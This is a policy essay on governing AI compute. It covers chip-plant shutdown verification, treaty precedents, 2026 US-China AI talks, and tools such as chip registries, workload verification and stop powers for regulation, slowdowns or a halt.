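Inspectors could confirm a chip plant's closure much more easily than they could check a workload. A working production line needs a steady supply of materials, electricity and staff, so inspectors would soon notice if a closed one started up again. They could also seal the machines and leave cameras behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants supported the TSMC process used for most AI chips in 2025, so there would be few to watch.

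Inspectors have a harder job if a plant stays open to make phone chips, because they have to check what it is producing. But AI chips are fairly easy to recognise, since they have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplication.

Governments would stop chip production soonest by closing the packaging plants. If they closed only the plants that make the wafers, part-finished chips would continue through packaging for some time. Either way, chips already sold would remain in use for years.

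If production stopped in January 2027, the world's stock would stop growing at about 52 million H100-equivalents, instead of passing 130 million by the end of that year. Because most of the stock is new, about 44 million would still be working at the end of 2030 and 32 million a year later if each chip lasted six years. The full 52 million could support about 1,800 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, so inspectors would still have to monitor existing chips.

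The cost to other industries depends on which production facilities governments close. The four main American designers of AI chips take only about 11% of advanced wafers, so closing the wafer plants would halt production of about eight wafers of other chips for every wafer of AI chips. Closing only the memory and packaging lines would do far less damage outside AI, but scientists who use AI chips for weather and physics simulations couldn't replace worn-out ones, and chipmakers would lose some of their most valuable customers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate them.

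Taiwan poses a political difficulty because it makes most of the chips and China regards it as Chinese territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The United States and its allies could also stop production without China's consent. This would slow foreign developers more than a ban on American training would, but it would not stop Huawei.

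### What earlier treaties offer

The IAEA is the obvious model for an inspection agency. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, which shows that continuous monitoring of industrial sites is possible. But nuclear material is radioactive and inspectors can detect tiny traces of it, whereas a training run leaves no such residue. The politics also differ, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and imposes compulsory inspections on the other members, while an AI treaty would have to inspect the most powerful countries most closely.

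The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member and covers private industry. Members have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The challenge inspections in MIRI's draft are modelled on the convention's but would be much easier to block. A single objection would stop an inspection under the draft, while under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments also gave up little of commercial value when they destroyed chemical weapons, whereas AI chips are the basis of a large industry.

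Rivals also have a long record of verifying each other's compliance directly. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, large vehicles leaving certain factories. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Neither country had to rely on an international agency. MIRI's draft keeps this advantage by letting the United States and China each run their own checks alongside the technical body's.

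The comparison with nuclear arms control fails mainly because the superpowers were counting a few thousand government-owned weapons, whereas AI chips number in the tens of millions and belong to companies in many countries. The superpowers also had comparable arsenals to bargain with, while the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, which is a long time in AI development. The 1987 INF Treaty broke down after the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it.

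### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By the end of November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but not to slow development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the warning system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

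President Trump and President Xi adopted the idea at a summit in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in what they call the new talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the phrase doesn't mean the talks cover the far more powerful systems that MIRI wants to ban.

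Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the summit, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and comparing fears about AI to hoaxes, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He also opposed working with China on the technology, saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

China has sounded more favourable to international cooperation, though that does not amount to an offer to stop. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The Chinese government described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

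In November, Bessent said the two countries would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced who would staff the warning system or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

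Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

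Under MIRI's draft for a joint halt, China could normally buy American AI chips for monitored data centres, so the United States would have to abandon much of its current chip policy. Access to those chips might also be one of the best inducements it could offer China.

Scher and colleagues outline gradual steps towards their treaty, starting with joint declarations and a secure line between officials. The agreements of late 2026 are roughly at that stage. Later steps include confidential yearly reports on powerful AI systems and data-centre locations, and advance notice of large training runs. Advance notice might be a practical next step because it requires domestic reporting laws but no foreign inspectors.

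### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that governments would keep such an agreement. A secret cluster of 29,000 H100s would be less than 0.1% of the world's stock, and its owner would gain more from it during a halt than during an open race, because every competitor would have stopped. Scher and colleagues reply that governments could combine many imperfect ways of detecting cheating, and that a large project would involve so many people that it would be hard to keep secret. They also argue that superintelligence would threaten the country that built it, so a government that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat.

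That last argument works only on leaders who share its proponents' view of the risk. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* acknowledges that the governments most likely to cheat are those that see superintelligence as a strategic asset. Trump's remarks suggest that he is not yet persuaded of the danger.

Military computing is another obstacle. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but MIRI admits that other members might consider this unfair. A complete exemption would defeat the purpose, because the draft's limit is so low that 290 H100s could break it. The best reply is that armed forces could keep using their existing models. Inspectors would have to confirm only that nobody was training large new ones, and could leave the military's other work alone.

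Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up an American lead, as some critics object, but they consider the danger of a race much greater. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of between one and ten people.

The provisions on force are harder to defend. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model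 is not an armed attack.

Under the draft, only members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. The council would review each strike, probably afterwards. If the United States or China carried out the strike, it could veto any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues reply that states would act in self-defence whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that explicit rules would deter violations and make abuse less likely. They treat force as a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions. Restrictions on chip sales should also leave most outsiders with too little computing power to need stopping. The threat of force might be credible against a small country that had hidden some chips. If the United States or China cheated, a more believable penalty would be that the other resumed training.

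## How the same tools serve regulation and slowdowns

No government has agreed to a halt, and there may never be one. People who want the tools for a halt often argue that they are worth building anyway, because regulators, export officials and treaty inspectors could use them too. The argument goes back to at least 2023, when an article in the magazine Asterisk proposed a chip registry and advance notice of large training runs as ordinary safety regulation. The author added that a government might be able to stop a run partway through, citing the precedent of Silk Road, an illegal online market that officials closed by finding the data centres that hosted it.

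### Which uses need which tools

The table compares seven tools with six uses. "Needed" means the use would fail or have serious gaps without the tool, and "helpful" means the use would work less well without it.

| Tool | Incident response | Routine regulation | Export control | Treaty verification | Slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
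| Chip registry | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Location verification | Helpful | Irrelevant | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Workload verification | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| On-chip controls | Helpful | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Stop powers | Needed | Helpful | Irrelevant | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
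| Drills | Needed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Export officials have managed without a registry since 2022, but a location check is of little use without a declared address to compare it with. Drills are rated only "helpful" for a halt because a halt takes weeks, so staff can learn from the first sites. On-chip controls are not rated "needed" for anything because inspectors can do the same job at any site they know about. The main reason to want these controls is to cover hidden sites, which inspectors can't.

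A halt needs five of the seven tools, and each of those five is also needed for at least two other uses. That supports the claim that the tools are useful for more than a halt, but some of those other uses, treaties and slowdowns, are as hypothetical as a halt. Governments already respond to incidents, regulate AI companies and control chip exports. Between them, these three existing uses need four of the five tools: reporting, a registry, location verification and stop powers. None of them needs the fifth, workload verification. A government that pays for workload verification is mostly preparing for a treaty, a slowdown or a halt, and should say so.

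### Five plans for a halt

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues took five plans that involve halting dangerous AI and asked which tools each would require. They listed 35 possible measures in six groups and rated how ready the technology was. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means that nobody has a working prototype or that important details are undefined.

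| Group | Examples | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, moving chips to declared sites | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip plants, restricting equipment, closing plants | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute monitoring | Setting thresholds, monitoring data centres, limits built into chips | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other monitoring | Reports on models' abilities, outside tests, auditors, whistleblowers, espionage | 4 | 2 | 1 |
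| Limiting the spread of models | Securing weights and algorithms, restricting open release | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | Tracking key researchers, banning some kinds of research | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 12 | 8 |

The eight low-rated measures are mostly new technology. Three involve chips: location tracking through secure hardware, built-in limits on how chips are used, and checks that new chips contain the required controls. Two would have developers tie models to particular hardware or make them impossible to fine-tune. The others are software that monitors AI workloads, AI systems that act as auditors, and controls on consumer computers. Some of the most intrusive measures, such as espionage and tracking key researchers, are rated high because governments already know how to do them.

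Barnett and colleagues devised the first two plans in the next table. Other researchers published the rest in 2024 and 2025.

| Plan | Aim | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Contain an emergency, then stop AI from becoming more capable | Worldwide compute monitoring, strict limits on training, bans on some research |
| Chip Production Moratorium | Stop the growth of computing power | Closing or inspecting chip plants |
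| A Narrow Path | Prevent superintelligence for two decades | National licensing based on compute thresholds, a ban on AI that improves itself, a treaty |
| Keep the Future Human | Prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people | Compute limits enforced by hardware, stricter liability |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Deter states from building destabilising AI | Threats of sabotage, export controls, security for weights and algorithms |

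These plans differ widely in their politics, with one relying on a treaty and another on threats between rivals. Yet all five require substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data-centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. Most also depend on keeping powerful models out of general circulation, and most rely on some measures rated "low". Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments must develop the technology before they need it. They want international chip tracking to start soon because it gets harder with every year of delay.

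The plans share the same tools partly because of how Barnett and colleagues chose them. They picked plans that involve a halt, and such plans usually start from compute. They also wrote two of the five plans, and warn that the other plans' authors may disagree with their assessments. They describe the paper as preliminary thoughts and a starting point for later work.

Some of the ratings are also out of date. Hardware-based location tracking was rated "low" in July 2025, but developers have since shown that ping-based checks work on H100s, so "medium" would be fairer now. The "high" rating for monitoring and restricting chips at the data-centre level looks generous, because that measure includes identifying workloads from external measurements, which researchers have tested mostly in simulations and on single chips.

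The case for a chip moratorium has weakened more with time than the case for the other proposals. Barnett and colleagues argued that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even if nobody governed existing chips, but only if governments acted soon enough. The stock of chips grew about 2.6-fold in the following year or so, and a moratorium would leave all of those chips running.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about readiness. They find that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible, because an agreement to report large training runs requires much less work from inspectors than a worldwide halt does.

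### One cluster, six uses

Suppose an American cloud company registers 20,000 H100s at a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to an American developer. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would take 145 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority's file on the cluster contains the address, the chips' serial numbers and public keys, three emergency contacts, the developer's training plans, and a list of the finished models stored there.

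Export officials would use the address, serial numbers and keys. Randomly checking 300 chips would probably reveal whether 1% of all the chips had gone missing. Between audits, officials could ping the chips, but they would also need a landmark server nearby.

A safety regulator would look at the training plans. If the developer books the whole cluster for 60 days, it can perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold but under California's and New York's. The regulator can calculate that from the booking, but it needs test results and risk assessments from the developer to judge whether the resulting model will be safe.

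If one of the finished models starts attacking hospitals, the duty desk looks up in the file which sites run it and calls their contacts. If the model uses 200 of a cluster's 2,500 servers, staff can switch off the 1,600 chips in those servers and leave the rest running. They also need a valid order and an engineer who has practised carrying one out, which the file can't provide.

A slowdown requires much more detail. Suppose a rule lets developers spend at most 15% of their compute on making models more capable. On this cluster, that would be 72,000 of the 480,000 chip-hours available each day. Auditors would need a log that sorts every job by purpose. They would also need logs from all the developer's other clusters, since the limit applies to the whole company and the developer could do the extra research on those clusters instead.

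Chinese inspectors working under a treaty could start from the same address and chip count, but they would not take an American agency's word for either. They would want to re-run samples of the work at a neutral site. They would also want to visit the data centre and install their own devices on its network, which Malaysia would have to allow.

In a halt, how often inspectors must check a cluster depends on the compute limit. The cluster would take 145 days to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so monthly visits could be enough. It would exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. A registered cluster with a cooperative owner is easier to check than an unregistered one, which the file doesn't cover.

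### Where the overlap ends

A regulator can achieve a lot by supervising a dozen well-known companies and checking samples of their work. Those companies want to sell their models, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Records covering 99% of the world's AI compute would be extremely good for regulation. During a halt, however, the remaining 1% would be about 520,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 18 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

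Speed also matters more for a halt than for regulation. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is reasonable for a regulator, but the largest data centre could finish a forbidden training run in less time. A national regulator can leave foreign chips to foreign regulators, but a halt that ignored them would mainly move training to other countries. More than a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up outside the United States.

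A long halt may also require limits on research and on the publication of model weights, which have little place in ordinary regulation. Limits on publication are already controversial. Willison (2026) describes an open letter of July 2026 in defence of open-weight models. Even Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, says it has never advocated a ban on such models.

A slowdown is in one respect harder to enforce than a halt. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips requires auditors to verify how many chips a company has and what each is doing. Otherwise the company can do forbidden work on chips the auditors can't see. Inspectors enforcing a total shutdown only have to confirm that the chips are off. A government that has a chip registry but can't verify workloads could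 therefore impose a crude halt more easily than a moderate slowdown.

### The push for a slowdown

Supporters of a slowdown now usually call it "pacing", after "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. According to Willison, the statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

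In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They warned that once AI automates its own development, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even though all would be better off if nobody raced.

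In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow down enough to make their models safe, which did not mean halting training. Amodei hoped this would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a federal law and rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

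Three of the November proposals would nonetheless give a government much of what it needs for a halt:

- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Outside experts would get roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether safety practices work as described. Banks already have supervisors who work alongside their staff, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. During a halt, they would be well placed to notice a forbidden training run.
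- **A power to block training.** The government could stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.
- **A waiting period.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help develop its successors. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

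Amodei also backs the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Together, his proposals use nearly every tool in the table of uses, although he opposes a halt.

A slowdown that uses a waiting period needs workload verification, because someone has to check that the developer uses a new model only for safety testing until the period ends. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash (a short identifying string) for each new version of a model. The wait would start when the auditor received the hash, and it might last 10 days at first and rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

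Filing a hash is easy, but somebody still has to check that the new model isn't secretly doing research on one of the company's clusters. Lifland adds that the company might get round the wait by using another company's model for its research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that verification technology should support, including that a set of chips is running one particular approved model. Amodo sells equipment for verification research, so it stands to gain from demand for that equipment.

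### How much time the proposals would buy

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend. It will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everybody.

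*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, expects the pause to do little to slow the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's median estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

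The gap between six weeks and three days exists because Anthropic's other research continues while the run waits. Researchers keep finding better methods, and the run benefits from them when it starts. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". It could lead to a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and rivals could steal the new methods in the meantime. A halt that banned large training runs but left research alone would have the same problem on a larger scale.

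Both figures can be right, because Amodei was describing the commercial sacrifice and Lifland was describing the effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Neither figure measures how well the delay serves its stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days.

Waiting periods do better. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates their effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland estimates their effect on two earlier milestones.

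| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimates are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland's assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Even so, neither set of estimates comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

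Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid, self-driven AI progress) by a year. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

To enforce the cap, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies log every job with its chip-hours, user, model, data and purpose, and that auditors check the log. A longer version with the same title, by Dean and Larsen (2026), concedes that the basic checks would not withstand companies' efforts to evade a real slowdown. Dean and Larsen think stronger checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that cheated could exceed a 15% allowance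 by 40%. The slowdown would then be weaker than it looked but still real, whereas an error that size would ruin a halt.

Critics of a slowdown worry most about China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the American advantage rests mainly on having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not on being a few months ahead in research. A slowdown would preserve that advantage, provided export controls held. Chip tracking helps enforce those controls, so it indirectly supports a slowdown even if no inspector uses it to check an American company. Lifland is less confident that the United States can act alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China.

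### Should governments build early?

The practical reason to build these tools early is that they take a long time to put in place. If chip sales keep up their pace, a registry started at the end of 2027 will have to account for about 80 million more H100-equivalents than one started a year earlier. Secure chips take years to design, and replacing old chips with them takes years more.

There is also a political case for preparing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder but expects governments to attempt some form of slowdown soon. Leicht argues that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out how to enforce one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly warns that, without preparation, a backlash against AI might produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

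The AI Futures Project's own *How to pace the US frontier* complicates this argument. The August paper argued that the US government could already make American companies slow down with essentially no preparation. For instance, it could order them to use all their computing to serve customers, which would amount to a temporary pause. That seems right for a few well-known companies, provided the government finds a legal basis and is willing to impose harsh penalties. Building the tools early would make a slowdown more precise, so that safety research and some training could continue, and would eventually extend it to foreign chips.

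**Powers spread to new purposes.** Critics fear that a government which builds these tools for catastrophes will use them for other things. The June 2026 order supports that fear, because it used export law to withdraw a chatbot from American customers, which Congress had not written the law to do. But the order also supports the case for writing a dedicated stop power, because it shows that officials can act without one. The government stretched an old power that provided for no hearing, published reasons or expiry date.

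The AI Futures Project notes that a cap on research computing would apply equally to every frontier company, whereas rules based on judgements about each company's risk would give a hostile government more room to punish a company it disliked. The power Amodei proposes, to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", would rely on such judgements. Lifland supports it despite what he calls "many huge problems", because he trusts the companies even less than the government.

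**Surveillance.** A list of data centres and chips intrudes mainly on companies, but monitoring researchers and their computers intrudes on people, as can detailed logs of what customers ask a model to do. Barnett and colleagues reply that targeted oversight now could spare people worse intrusion later, since controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures and might be impossible. This is persuasive for chip tracking, which gets harder with delay, but it doesn't justify collecting every kind of data in advance, because officials can misuse a database as soon as it exists. The Sacramento electricity company used its meters for billing before police asked for its customers' records.

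These tools can create false confidence. A registry that contains 99% of chips looks complete, and officials who have used it successfully against smugglers might assume it would also support a halt. Anthropic's six-week delay can mislead too, because it sounds much longer than its estimated effect. The best protection is to measure what the tools miss. An authority could pay a team to hide 200 chips from a cluster of 20,000, or to disguise a training run, and publish how often its inspectors found them. It should also set a separate standard for each use, since checks that are good enough for export control may be far too weak for a halt.

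**Resistance to ordinary regulation.** Companies may fight a reporting law they would otherwise accept if they see it as the first step towards a shutdown. They have some grounds for suspicion. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown, which they described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. If supporters played down the connection, critics who had read such letters would trust them less.

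A better reply is to separate the laws. A reporting law can be justified by its own benefits, and a stop power can have its own trigger, safeguards and vote in Congress. Leicht also thinks much of the hostility comes from vagueness, because opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't. Some companies may be less hostile than this objection implies. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has said it hopes to contribute to the tools for a slowdown.

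### What to build first

The table of uses suggests that tools needed for existing uses should come first, starting with those that take the least time to build. Work on technologies that take longer to build has to start early, even though governments will use them last.

| Order | What to build | Uses that need it | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting, and drills with the emergency contacts | Five for reporting, one for drills | Passing a law and staffing an office |
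| 2 | A stop power limited to emergencies, with an appeal and an expiry date | Three | Agreement in Congress |
| 3 | A chip registry, then location verification | Four and three | Tracing chips already sold |
| 4 | Workload verification | Three | Research and trials at real data centres |
| 5 | On-chip controls | None, though five uses would benefit | Designing secure chips and replacing old ones |

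Reporting comes first because it costs little and nearly everything else depends on it. A registry is needed for more uses than a stop power is, but officials can use a stop power as soon as Congress passes it, and the next dangerous incident may happen before a registry is ready. Work on the two can proceed in parallel, since different people would do it.

Early research matters most for the last two rows. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, set up test sites and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes. None of this commits a government to a slowdown, and a working data centre would settle many of the arguments about cost and secrecy.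 Designers could likewise start hardening chips now and leave any limits switched off.

The table omits the tracking of researchers because only a long halt would require it. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology as ready, so a government would gain little by starting before it had decided on a halt.
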